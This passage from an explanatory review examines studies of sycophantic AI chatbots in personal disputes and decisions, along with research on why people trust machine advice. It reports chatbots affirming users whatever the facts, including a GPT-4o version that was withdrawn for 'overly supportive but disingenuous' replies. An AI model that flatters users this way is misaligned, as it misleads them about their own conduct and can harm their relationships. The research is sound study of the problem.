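Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in studies 2a and 3 they were 13% more likely to say they would use the same AI again for similar questions. Their trust in the AI's competence and integrity rose by 6% to 9%. The effects on people's judgements of the conflict held across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI, although in study 2a affirmation raised the sense of being right more among people who viewed AI favourably.

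### The missing comparison

Cheng and colleagues call the comparison condition "nonsycophantic", which could suggest a balanced adviser. It was in fact an adviser who told participants they were wrong. Scientific American describes it more plainly as a model "instructed to be critical". None of the three studies included people who read no reply, so the effect of affirmation and the effect of disapproval come as a single sum:

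*affirmed − criticised = (affirmed − no reply) + (no reply − criticised)*

In study 3 the sum is 1.04 points. Affirmation accounts for all of it if people who had talked to no chatbot would have rated themselves at 4.2, but if they would have rated themselves at 5.2, affirmation did nothing and criticism made people doubt themselves. The actual baseline may well be somewhere between the two, but the data don't show where.

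Criticism could account for most of the difference. In the main example of the previous section, approval should raise a user's belief by 14 points and disapproval should lower it by 33, so approval makes up 30% of the gap. Applied to study 3, that share would be about 0.3 points of the 1.04-point difference. This is an illustration, and people may not weigh approval and disapproval so evenly. As Conlon and Schwardmann note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), several experiments have found that people sometimes believe good news about themselves more readily than bad news. That would increase the share due to affirmation.

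Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral condition, explaining that people often took supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval. For example, if a user writes that he has stopped answering his brother's calls and asks how to word a birthday card, a reply that only drafts the card could seem to accept his silence. A group that talks to no chatbot would avoid this problem, because its members would have no reply to misread.

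The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise have done. For someone who would have asked a blunt friend, it is the gap between approval and disapproval. In the vignettes, this is also the gap between what GPT-4o and Reddit told the posters, so it reflects a real difference in advice. The live chat had no independent judgment like Reddit's, and the disapproving chatbot criticised people whatever they had done, including any who had behaved well. Affirmed participants felt more in the right than criticised ones, but we can't tell which group judged itself more accurately.

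### An experiment with a no-chatbot group

Conlon and Schwardmann, two economists at Carnegie Mellon University, did include a group without a chatbot. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific and gave each ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty. They took the set from earlier research so that they couldn't pick decisions likely to produce a particular result. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on the participant's values. In one, the participant received $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters would double the amount sent, but there was a 10% chance it would be lost.

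Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a substantial amount. For about a third of their decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For the rest, they first talked for around three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, starting from a message that described the decision and their leaning. Half of these conversations used a chatbot set up to resemble consumer products such as ChatGPT. The other half used a more sycophantic version that was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

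The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, and on average 62% of the arguments it raised in a conversation were supportive. In all thirty tasks, it was also more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical. Conlon and Schwardmann gave the opening messages to 54 other models and found that this level of sycophancy was typical.

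Yet people who talked to the ordinary chatbot moved away from their initial leaning, on average. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, measuring the gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices in a task are spread. Without a chatbot, the two sides ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 smaller, with each side moving about 0.1 towards the other. After a conversation with the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.03 smaller, which could easily be chance.

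Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning. In the experiment, the gap instead narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the change was statistically reliable by a lenient standard. It widened with similar reliability in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Results for moral decisions did not differ reliably from the others.

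The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their mind, even at random, moved away from their leaning. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with participants' stated confidence, the overall narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot, an improvement that random changes of mind can't explain.

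Participants also became more certain that they had made the best choice, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 on the rest. This was certainty about their final choice, which often differed a little from the one they had been leaning towards. Their confidence that the right answer lay on the side they had first favoured did not reliably rise. So affirmation in this experiment made people surer, on average, of a view that the conversation had partly corrected.

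The more sycophantic chatbot is more concerning because it raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically reliable. People also rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants liked affirmation better than criticism, since people may like affirmation but dislike too much of it.

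### How new information can outweigh one-sided support

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot told people things they had overlooked. Someone leaning towards an option has probably already thought of most of the arguments for it, so hearing them again should change little, whereas an argument for the other side may be new.

Suppose a decision has ten good arguments on each side, and a person has already thought of eight for the option they favour and three against it. A chatbot raises six arguments in favour and four against. On average, 1.2 of the supporting arguments and 2.8 of the opposing ones will be new to the person. Most of what they learn therefore counts against their leaning, even though most of the reply supports it. If the chatbot instead raises eight arguments in favour and two against, they learn an average of 1.6 supporting arguments and 1.4 opposing ones, which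 roughly cancel out.

The figures for what the person already knows are invented. The two mixtures are close to those in the experiment, where supporting arguments made up 62% of the ordinary chatbot's total and 77% of the more sycophantic one's. As in the experiment, the ordinary chatbot pulls the person away from their leaning, and the more sycophantic one barely does.

Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that a little flattery may make people more willing to listen to a counterargument, and that people may discount a chatbot's praise as they would an advertisement. Their data don't separate these possibilities from the effect of overlooked arguments. The data do count against the idea that obvious flattery backfires, since the more sycophantic chatbot would then have driven people further from their leanings. Extra thinking time is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect was no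 larger on tasks where people deliberated for longer. Across the tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattery did.

### Whether these decisions resemble personal quarrels

The experiment is good evidence about some of the decisions people bring to chatbots. A user choosing between two savings accounts can describe both fully, and the chatbot may well know something relevant that the user doesn't. In such cases, a sycophantic chatbot can apparently still be helpful.

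The opening message in the experiment described the whole problem, but a user's account of a quarrel often leaves out the facts most likely to change their mind, such as what the other person saw, meant or was dealing with at the time. The chatbot can still suggest general possibilities, for instance that a partner who went silent may have been exhausted. Whether affirmation leaves people surer of their first view may depend largely on how often ordinary chatbots make such suggestions. The affirming chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chats rarely did, but the researchers had told it to take the user's side.

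People also have more to defend in a quarrel than in these tasks. Participants in the economic tasks had formed their leanings minutes earlier and could drop them without embarrassment. The moral tasks mostly concerned a few dollars or a hypothetical policy, and participants never had to say whether they had wronged someone they loved. Payment for good answers may also have made participants more open to correction than a person who wants to hear that an argument was someone else's fault.

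Conlon and Schwardmann can fairly reply that the experts expected distortion in these same tasks and were wrong. They also point to other cases where ordinary chatbots had little effect on opinions. By their account, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models didn't shift attitudes on four divisive political issues, although more extreme versions sometimes did. An experiment combining the two designs would be more conclusive. People would describe a real conflict, rate how far they were in the right, and then be randomly assigned to an ordinary chatbot, a critical one or none.

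### What chat logs can add

Logs of real conversations are less artificial than experiments. Researchers can use them to measure how often a chatbot endorses a user's conduct, and whether the user's wording becomes more certain over weeks. They can also find cases where a user quotes the chatbot's verdict as proof, as the driver did with her "see?".

Chat logs can't show what the user would have believed without the chatbot. People who are already growing more certain may write angrier, more one-sided messages, which may draw more agreement. Affirmation and certainty would then rise together in the log even if affirmation had no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann had a similar problem with their transcripts, because what the chatbot said depended partly on what participants had told it. They therefore repeated the analysis using only the chatbot's first replies to opening messages that were the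 same for everyone. Participants who got more one-sided replies still tended to move less away from their leanings, but the relationship was about a third weaker.

A log also records only what people type. A user who writes "I knew it" may have doubts an hour later, and one who argues with the chatbot may still end up convinced. The other party's version is missing, so a reader can't tell whether the user's growing confidence was justified. If people donate their logs because something went badly wrong, the collection will contain more harmful conversations than ordinary use does. It could still show in detail how such conversations develop, but not how common they are.

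The table below sets these results beside those from the number puzzle of Batista and Griffiths.

| Study | Chatbot or reply | Comparison condition | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2a | Affirming | Disapproving reply | In the right; willing to repair (1 to 7) | +2.04; −1.45 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2b | Affirming | Disapproving reply | In the right; willing to repair (1 to 7) | +1.53; −1.03 |
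| Cheng and colleagues, 3 | Affirming, eight turns | Disapproving chatbot | In the right; willing to repair (1 to 7) | +1.04; −0.49 |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, mildly sycophantic | No chatbot | Gap between people with opposite leanings | 0.22 standard deviations narrower |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, mildly sycophantic | No chatbot | Certainty about the final choice | +0.12 to +0.14 standard deviations |
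| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic | No chatbot | Gap between people with opposite leanings | No reliable change |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random examples | Change in confidence in a guess (0 to 100) | +5.4, against −56.8 |

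## Why a machine's answer can seem objective and authoritative

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' research rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the conflict about as much as when they believed a person had written it. This finding fits poorly with the common explanation that people give weight to a chatbot's agreement because they think machines are impartial and well informed. Researchers were studying the belief in impartial machines long before ChatGPT existed, and their mixed results help explain this finding.

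### From a label to a belief

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that whatever comes from a machine is accurate and unbiased. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) describes it as part of a theory of how people decide what to believe online. In this theory, a feature of a website or device brings a rule of thumb to mind, and the user applies it to judge the content quickly.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a fight with her brother. She sees the name of an AI product at the top of the screen and knows that no person wrote the reply. She associates computers with calculation, and therefore with accuracy and a lack of feelings or grudges. She assumes the reply has these qualities too, so she can conclude, without examining the chatbot's reasons, that its verdict against her brother is fair.

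Sundar says that for someone to use a heuristic, they have to notice the cue, and the heuristic has to come easily to mind and seem relevant to the matter at hand. In personal disputes, it may often seem irrelevant. Someone can believe that computers are objective about bank balances and still think that belief has no bearing on a marital dispute.

People often don't know they have used a heuristic. According to Sundar, they can seldom explain why they accepted a message and just say that it seemed credible. This makes self-reports hard to interpret. Few of Cheng and colleagues' participants mentioned objectivity when they wrote about the AI, but they could have used a machine heuristic without being aware of it.

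Liao and Sundar (2022) write in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* that people rely more on heuristics when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the content. A person cares deeply about the answer during a quarrel, which should motivate them to read it carefully, but they may be too tired or upset to do so.

Sundar expected a human-like interface to weaken the machine heuristic and strengthen the sense of dealing with a social being, which he thought might make emotional content more credible. His example was Ramona, an online chatbot that was very good at getting strangers to trust and confide in it. Modern chatbots differ from the machines he had in mind because they are labelled as machines and also write like a sympathetic person, so they give both cues at once.

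### Experiments on the machine heuristic

Sundar based the idea partly on an experiment he ran with Clifford Nass. They showed people identical online news stories and varied who had supposedly chosen them. People rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar attributes this to people assuming that a machine has no ideology. However, the most popular source was "other users", not the computer.

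Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, tested the belief more directly. In their study, 160 people booked a flight through a chat agent that was either a human or a machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the agent then asked for credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to give them. They also responded to five statements that measured their trust in machines. People who believed strongly in the machine heuristic were more willing than others to give their details to the machine, but no more willing to give them to the human. General trust doesn't explain this result, because people who simply trust everyone would have been more willing to disclose to both. But the belief here was that machines are safe with a card number, and people who hold it may not also believe that machines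 judge quarrels fairly.

In *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026), 233 people saw a short tweet making an accurate or inaccurate factual claim in the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the tweet as more objective and accurate and its source as more credible. Across the whole sample, though, ratings did not differ significantly between the human and AI profiles.

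If the belief were only about machines, it should raise ratings of the bot but not of the journalist. The label mattered little, which suggests that the questionnaire also measures a general readiness to trust. Jung and colleagues did find a difference between the two profiles among the strongest believers, but only in an unplanned analysis. Tandoc, Lim and Wu, in *Man vs. Machine?*, likewise found no overall difference in credibility when they told 420 people in Singapore that a human, an algorithm or both had written a news article.

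### Taking no side and knowing more

Objectivity and authority are different qualities. A lawyer for one side, for example, may know the case thoroughly without being impartial. The machine heuristic can include both qualities. *Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item scale for measuring this belief and found six sets of words that people apply to machines. "Fair" and "expert" belong to separate sets, and another set is "rigid", so the stereotype is partly negative.

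Philosophers call someone an epistemic authority when others accept that person's word because he or she knows more. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Hauswald's (2025) argument that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because users know less than the system, can't see how it reaches its answers and defer to it, much as they do with human experts. It also cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning.

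Being labeled a machine and using an impersonal tone mainly make a chatbot seem objective. Its authority comes more from the text itself, especially its apparent breadth of knowledge. The driver who cited "a million therapists" was relying on that breadth. *New contexts, old heuristics* (2024), a study of 54 young people in the New York and Bangalore areas, reports that participants used a similar rule of thumb, that generative AI can settle their doubts because it "aggregates perspectives". People interviewed in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* often assumed that chatbots had "read" and "understood" the sources they linked to, so they expected the answers to reflect those sources accurately.

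Broad training is an advantage for some questions. A model trained on a great deal of writing about relationships may well recognise a common pattern that the user has missed, but it has only the user's account of this particular relationship.

AI can also gain authority because people see it as neutral. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), respondents described high trust in automation in India and little openness about what goes into AI systems or how they behave. The paper concludes that the image of AI as "neutral" and "human-free" made people readier to accept its authority. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Kapania and colleagues (2022) found that users in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe regardless of the stakes. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they concern AI in general, not conversations about private life.

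The table sets out what each cue may suggest to a user and why it is a poor guide in a personal dispute.

| Cue | What a user may infer | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The name of an AI product | It is objective | Training can make a model favour whoever is asking |
| Impersonal wording | It is objective | A one-sided verdict can use the same wording |
| Fluent prose | It is competent | Models write fluently about subjects they get wrong |
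| Length | It has considered the matter fully | A model can expand any answer at almost no cost |
| Confident wording | It has good grounds | The wording may not match the chance of being right |
| Breadth of knowledge | It has weighed many opinions | It knows one side of this dispute |

### Length and confident wording

Length can be a sensible cue when a person gives the advice, because a friend who writes three careful pages has at least spent time on the problem. Liao and Sundar recommend "expensive cues", which take effort or resources to produce and are therefore harder to fake. Chatbots can produce long, polished answers easily, so length and polish are now much weaker evidence of an answer's quality, although readers may still treat them as they did before.

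Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much length and confident wording change belief. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, either trivia or multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level. Each question came with an answer and an explanation from a language model (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o), and participants estimated the probability that the answer was right.

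In one part of the study, with 179 of the participants, the model expressed its answers in nine styles, which combined a level of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones were 24 to 34. Responses that gave only the answer and the level of confidence were about nine words long.

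Participants gave higher probabilities to answers with surer wording and to answers with longer explanations. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio from the earlier section applied to experimental results. The results were 25 times as probable if longer explanations raised confidence as if length made no difference. For each step up in confident wording, the factor was over 100. These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, not the size of the difference.

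The extra words didn't help people tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, guessing would pick out the correct one 50% of the time. Participants gave the correct one the higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. So a longer explanation made them more confident in right and wrong answers alike.

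Confident wording could in principle be a better guide to whether an answer is correct. Steyvers and colleagues also measured the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which users don't normally see. These ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% or 60% of the time. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

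A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably match these probabilities. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models to rate their confidence in their answers to reasoning problems. All five overestimated their chance of being correct, by 20% to 60%. People who did about as well as the better models were far less overconfident.

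Both studies used questions with known answers and models that are now old. In a quarrel, the user knows much more than the chatbot about what happened, so a long reply may do little to persuade them about events they remember clearly. It could have more effect on their view of who was in the right, because they have less to check that against. If a chatbot writes four paragraphs on why skipping the wedding was justified, the user may take the length as a sign of a strong case.

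### Moral and personal questions

People don't always favour machines. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the reverse, algorithm appreciation. Their participants moved their estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

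One difference between the two findings is that Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes. A user who asks a chatbot to judge a quarrel rarely sees its mistakes. If the chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, the user can look it up and trust the chatbot less afterwards, but the user can't look up who was at fault on Christmas Eve. Users may therefore have little reason to become averse to the chatbot's advice, even when it is bad.

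The task also matters, because machines have a better reputation for forecasts and numerical estimates than for moral judgement. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 people rated their willingness to ask an AI for moral advice at an average of 2.38, on a scale whose midpoint, 3, meant "somewhat". They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence, and favoured more than moderate regulation of the moral information that chatbots share.

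Attitudes to machines are also mixed within the same population. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024), Inie asked more than 450 people from over 30 countries to choose which fictional AI product in each pair they would trust more and explain why. Inie found four lines of reasoning in their answers, including "human favoritism" and "Wicked world, tame computers". In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, nearly 60% of participants' comments about AI assistants were broadly positive, but 16% expressed hesitation or caution.

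Some people apply a negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines can't make subtle, subjective judgements. But *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a study of how people view automated moderation of online content, found that users who distrust other people tend to view machines more positively. If this carries over to private disputes, someone whose friend has just let them down might be especially open to a chatbot's opinion.

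A low average willingness to ask for moral advice is therefore weak evidence about the people who do ask. The many users who talk to chatbots about their relationships presumably expect to get something from it, and they may not think of it as moral advice. Someone who asks for help wording a text to an ex, for example, can also receive a verdict on the breakup.

### Why people can rate a source lower and still follow it

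One possible explanation for Cheng and colleagues' result is that stated trust and actual influence are separate. Liao and Sundar treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and point out that reliance also depends on factors such as workload, time pressure and self-confidence. A person with nobody else to ask at two in the morning may rely on an adviser they would rate poorly in a survey.

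Steyvers and colleagues found that people can rely on a model's answers with little justification. On multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, although it was right only about half the time. They had few better options, since when they rejected the model's answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model would have been right in 39%. On personal matters, Luettgau and colleagues state their conclusion in the title of a 2025 paper, *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but it does not Improve Their Well-being*, which is cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025).

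Even language models give different results when researchers measure their trust in different ways. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models asked to rate their trust gave human experts higher scores than algorithms. When the same models saw how well an expert and an algorithm had performed and had to pick one, they generally picked the algorithm, even though it had done worse. This is at most a parallel to human behavior, but it shows that a trust rating can be a bad predictor of a choice.

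Because trust and reliance are separate, people can rate a reply poorly and still be influenced by it. That doesn't explain why the label made no measurable difference to the reply's influence. The second explanation accounts for this better, because it holds that readers respond mainly to what the reply says and that its source matters little once they have read it.

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. Its 238 participants filled in questionnaires on astrology and personality and played an investment game. Each then read invented predictions about how they would invest in future, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received favourable predictions, and the rest received unfavourable ones.

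On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI's predictions about as valid as those from personality psychology, and 0.66 points more valid than those from astrology. They rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, and this gap was much the same for all three sources. The content of a prediction therefore affected its rating more than its supposed source did. People who believed one kind of prediction also tended to believe the others, which, like Jung and colleagues' results, suggests a general readiness to believe.

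A label can have a large effect in other settings. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Participants played against a human or a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew that they were bots. The label may matter less for advice because readers can weigh an argument without predicting what its source will do or deciding what they owe it, as players in the game must.

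The content explanation has better support so far, but the machine heuristic could still have contributed to Cheng and colleagues' results. An AI label might have two effects that cancel out, making people trust the reply more because a machine seems impartial and less because a machine can't know what a family quarrel is like.

The effect could also be limited to a minority of people. Suppose a quarter of participants believe strongly in the machine heuristic and the AI label moves their ratings by 0.4 points, while everyone else ignores it. The average effect would be 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With about 400 people per label, as in study 2b, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

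Cheng and colleagues varied the tone and the label in separate studies, and no group read a friendly reply that they believed a person had written. Every participant therefore saw at least one sign of a machine. Sundar told Penn State that people who trust machines highly need only subtle signs that they are dealing with one. If one sign is enough, removing only the label or only the tone would change nothing, which is what Cheng and colleagues found. An experiment that removed both would test this explanation.

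## How the absence of visible allegiance adds weight to agreement

A chatbot's agreement can gain weight simply because the user sees no reason for it to take their side, even if they have no particular beliefs about machines. Listeners usually know something about a speaker's loyalties and interests, and they take these into account. When a mother says that her son deserved a promotion, listeners don't treat her as a neutral judge of his work. A chatbot seems to have no such loyalties or interests, so the user may see no reason to discount its agreement.

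### Loyalty as a rival explanation

In 1971 the social psychologist Harold Kelley described the discounting principle, which holds that people give each plausible cause of an event less credit when there are several. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister over a loan, and her best friend tells her, "You were right." The friend may have said so because it was true or because she is loyal. Both explain the remark about equally well, so it is weak evidence of who was right. If someone with no tie to either sister says the same thing, truth becomes the more likely explanation.

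Kelley also described the reverse, which he called augmentation. If the sister's own husband says the woman was right, he is speaking against his loyalties, and listeners should take him more seriously than they would take a neutral person.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) separate a source's bias from its expertise. They define expertise as the perceived correlation between the source's reports and what later turns out to be true, and bias as the expected difference between the report and the truth. A listener can correct for a bias of known size. If a seller's friend usually values cars £500 too high, a buyer can subtract £500 and still learn from the estimate. Verdicts on quarrels are harder to correct. If a friend would say "you were right" whatever had happened, the listener learns nothing from hearing it.

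### The classic experiments

Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested a version of this idea in 1962. Participants heard a recording of two graduate students talking, which they took for a live conversation in another room. Some believed the students knew someone was listening, and others believed they were overhearing a private conversation. The second group moved further towards the students' opinions, presumably because people who don't know they have an audience can't be trying to influence it. The difference appeared mainly among listeners with a personal stake in the topic. Timothy Brock and Lee Becker reported in 1965 that arguments listeners didn't want to hear were no more persuasive when overheard. A chatbot's agreement in a personal quarrel meets both conditions, since the topic matters to the user and the message is welcome.

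In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken presented people with a pro-environment speech after describing the speaker's background or audience in a way that suggested either a pro-business or a pro-environment speech. The speech was more persuasive, and the speaker seemed less biased, when it contradicted what people expected. Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two reasons to distrust a speaker. The speaker may have seen only part of the evidence (knowledge bias) or may be unwilling to say what they really think (reporting bias). A best friend often has both biases, because she has heard only one side of the quarrel and wants to stay friends.

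George Goethals and Richard Nelson studied agreement itself in 1973, so their experiment is the closest of the three to the chatbot case. Participants watched interviews with two students and judged either which would do better academically, a question of fact, or which they liked more, a question of taste. They then learned that someone else agreed with them, and that this person's way of judging people was either similar to theirs or different. On the factual question, agreement from a dissimilar person raised confidence more, since a shared outlook could not explain it. Agreement from a similar person raised confidence more on the question of taste.

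A quarrel involves questions of both fact and value. On a factual question, such as whether the sister promised to repay the loan by March, a chatbot's agreement might impress the user precisely because the chatbot is so unlike them. But the user may care more about what people with similar values think when the question is partly about values, such as whether it was unkind to ask for the money at a funeral. The chatbot's difference from the user could then count against it.

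These three experiments are old, and none appears to have had a large preregistered replication. Brock and Becker's study narrowed the first result. Wood and Eagly found the second experiment's pattern again in 1981, but their study came from the same research group.

Discounting is also often incomplete. Edward Jones and Victor Harris found in 1967 that readers of an essay defending Fidel Castro thought its writer favoured him to some extent, even when they knew the writer had not chosen the position. Many later studies have found the same. This suggests that people may discount a loyal friend's agreement too little, which would narrow the gap between the weight they give it and the weight they give a chatbot's.

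People may discount a friend's agreement only temporarily. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave readers the same articles under the names of trusted or distrusted sources. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but a month later the difference had disappeared, apparently because people no longer connected the argument with its source. Later researchers found this delayed effect only under fairly narrow conditions. Where it occurs, someone who discounted a friend's "you were right" may remember weeks later only that somebody agreed.

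### The same sentence from a friend, a stranger and a chatbot

The likelihood ratio from the earlier section can express discounting in numbers. Let *L* be the chance that a speaker would agree with the user regardless of the facts. Otherwise, the speaker judges the case on its merits. Then:

*chance of agreeing = L + (1 − L) × chance of agreeing on the merits*

Suppose anyone who judges the loan quarrel on its merits would back the woman 80% of the time if she was right and 20% if she was wrong. She starts out 50% confident that she was right, and each speaker tells her, "You were right to ask for the money back." All the values in the table are invented, except that the hidden leaning in the last row puts the chatbot's rate of approving people in the wrong close to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues measured on Reddit posts.

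| Speaker | Would agree regardless (*L*) | Agrees if she was right | Agrees if she was wrong | Ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best friend | 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Stranger | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Chatbot, if she sees no reason for it to side with her | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Chatbot, with a hidden leaning towards the user | 40% | 88% | 52% | 1.7 | 63% |

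On these assumptions, the chatbot's sentence deserves about as much weight as the friend's, but the woman gives it as much as the stranger's. Her zero in the second column is wrong, although she reasons correctly from what she can see.

Unlike agreement, criticism always comes from a judgement on the merits, because a speaker who agrees regardless never criticises. In this example, "you were wrong" should lower her belief to 20% whoever says it, including the loyal friend.

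The example leaves out what the speakers know. A friend who was in the room when the sister borrowed the money is a witness as well as an ally, and a user impressed by a chatbot's neutrality may overlook the advantage of the friend's first-hand knowledge.

### A reason to agree that the user cannot see

A chatbot usually has no connection with the people in a quarrel. It won't be at the next family dinner, and it won't lose a friend by telling the user they behaved badly. Concerns like these are the usual reasons for a human adviser to be less than honest, and a user who checks whether the chatbot has them will correctly conclude that it doesn't.

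The chatbot is inclined to agree because its training rewarded replies that people approved of. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, quote OpenAI's explanation that the version of GPT-4o it withdrew gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies because it had been optimised for short-term user satisfaction. The company also gains when users come back, so it has an interest in the user's approval even though it has no stake in the dispute.

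In Eagly's terms, a chatbot can have both kinds of bias. Users can notice its knowledge bias, because they typed the account themselves, but nothing in the conversation reveals its reporting bias. A friend's loyalty, by contrast, shows in years of shared history and in how she talks about other people.

This also explains how a chatbot can seem fair and still be one-sided. An even tone and a lack of personal ties are good signs that an adviser has no favourite among the people in a dispute, but they don't show whether the adviser leans towards whoever is asking.

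### Whether people think chatbots are trying to persuade them

This explanation requires people to see chatbots as less partisan than human advisers. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 2,116 participants. In each study, everyone read the same message arguing against their own view, and the researchers varied who had supposedly written it.

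In the first study, on universal healthcare, participants rated the message's source as less biased when they thought it was ChatGPT than when they thought it was another participant (4.14 against 4.64). They also rated ChatGPT as less intent on persuading them (5.17 against 5.59) and more informative (6.16 against 5.30). In the second study, the human source was a healthcare expert, and the gap in perceived persuasive intent was wider (5.26 against 6.54). The expert's knowledge didn't make them seem impartial, which fits Birnbaum and Stegner's distinction between expertise and bias.

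The other two studies compared an AI with a social media influencer on vaccination and with an advocacy group on gun control. In both, people were more receptive to the opposing view when it came from the AI. Influencers and advocacy groups have obvious reasons to push a position, so these comparisons probably make AI look especially neutral. The comparison with another participant is closer to asking a stranger online, and the difference in perceived intent there was only 0.42 points.

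In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala says the team expected AI to do well partly because people believe it "has no persuasive intent". The ratings support only the weaker claim that people see less persuasive intent in AI than in humans. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) similarly cites this research as evidence that people see chatbots as "neutral" or "objective", although it only compared AI with particular human sources.

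Lu and colleagues' messages also contradicted the reader. People have a motive to look for bias in the source of an unwelcome argument, and an apparently neutral source makes that harder. They have less reason to look when they are told they were right, so a chatbot's neutrality may matter more when it disagrees with them than when it affirms them.

Perceived neutrality doesn't always make a message more persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written political messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People told that a human had written the messages moved about one point more than those told it was an AI, a difference that could easily be chance. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no sign that a chatbot lost influence when presented as a human expert. The paper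 credits the facts the chatbot supplied, not any perception of it as impartial.

People may even think less of personal advice when they know it came from a chatbot. In one study reported in *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read identical advice from ChatGPT, but some believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew ChatGPT had written it rated it as less effective and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it. A reader can believe that a chatbot has no agenda and also that it doesn't understand people well enough to give advice.

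### What happens when a stake becomes visible

If people give a chatbot's agreement extra weight because they see no stake, they should give it less weight once they learn of a stake. Experiments that reveal a stake to participants can test this, and their results vary.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the clearest effect. Participants discussed a policy with a campaign's chatbot, and two groups saw disclosure cards that were identical except that one also described the chatbot's intent to persuade and its methods. The fuller card reduced persuasion by 6.83 points. People who saw it were also more aware of persuasion tactics and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they hadn't lost interest in the conversation.

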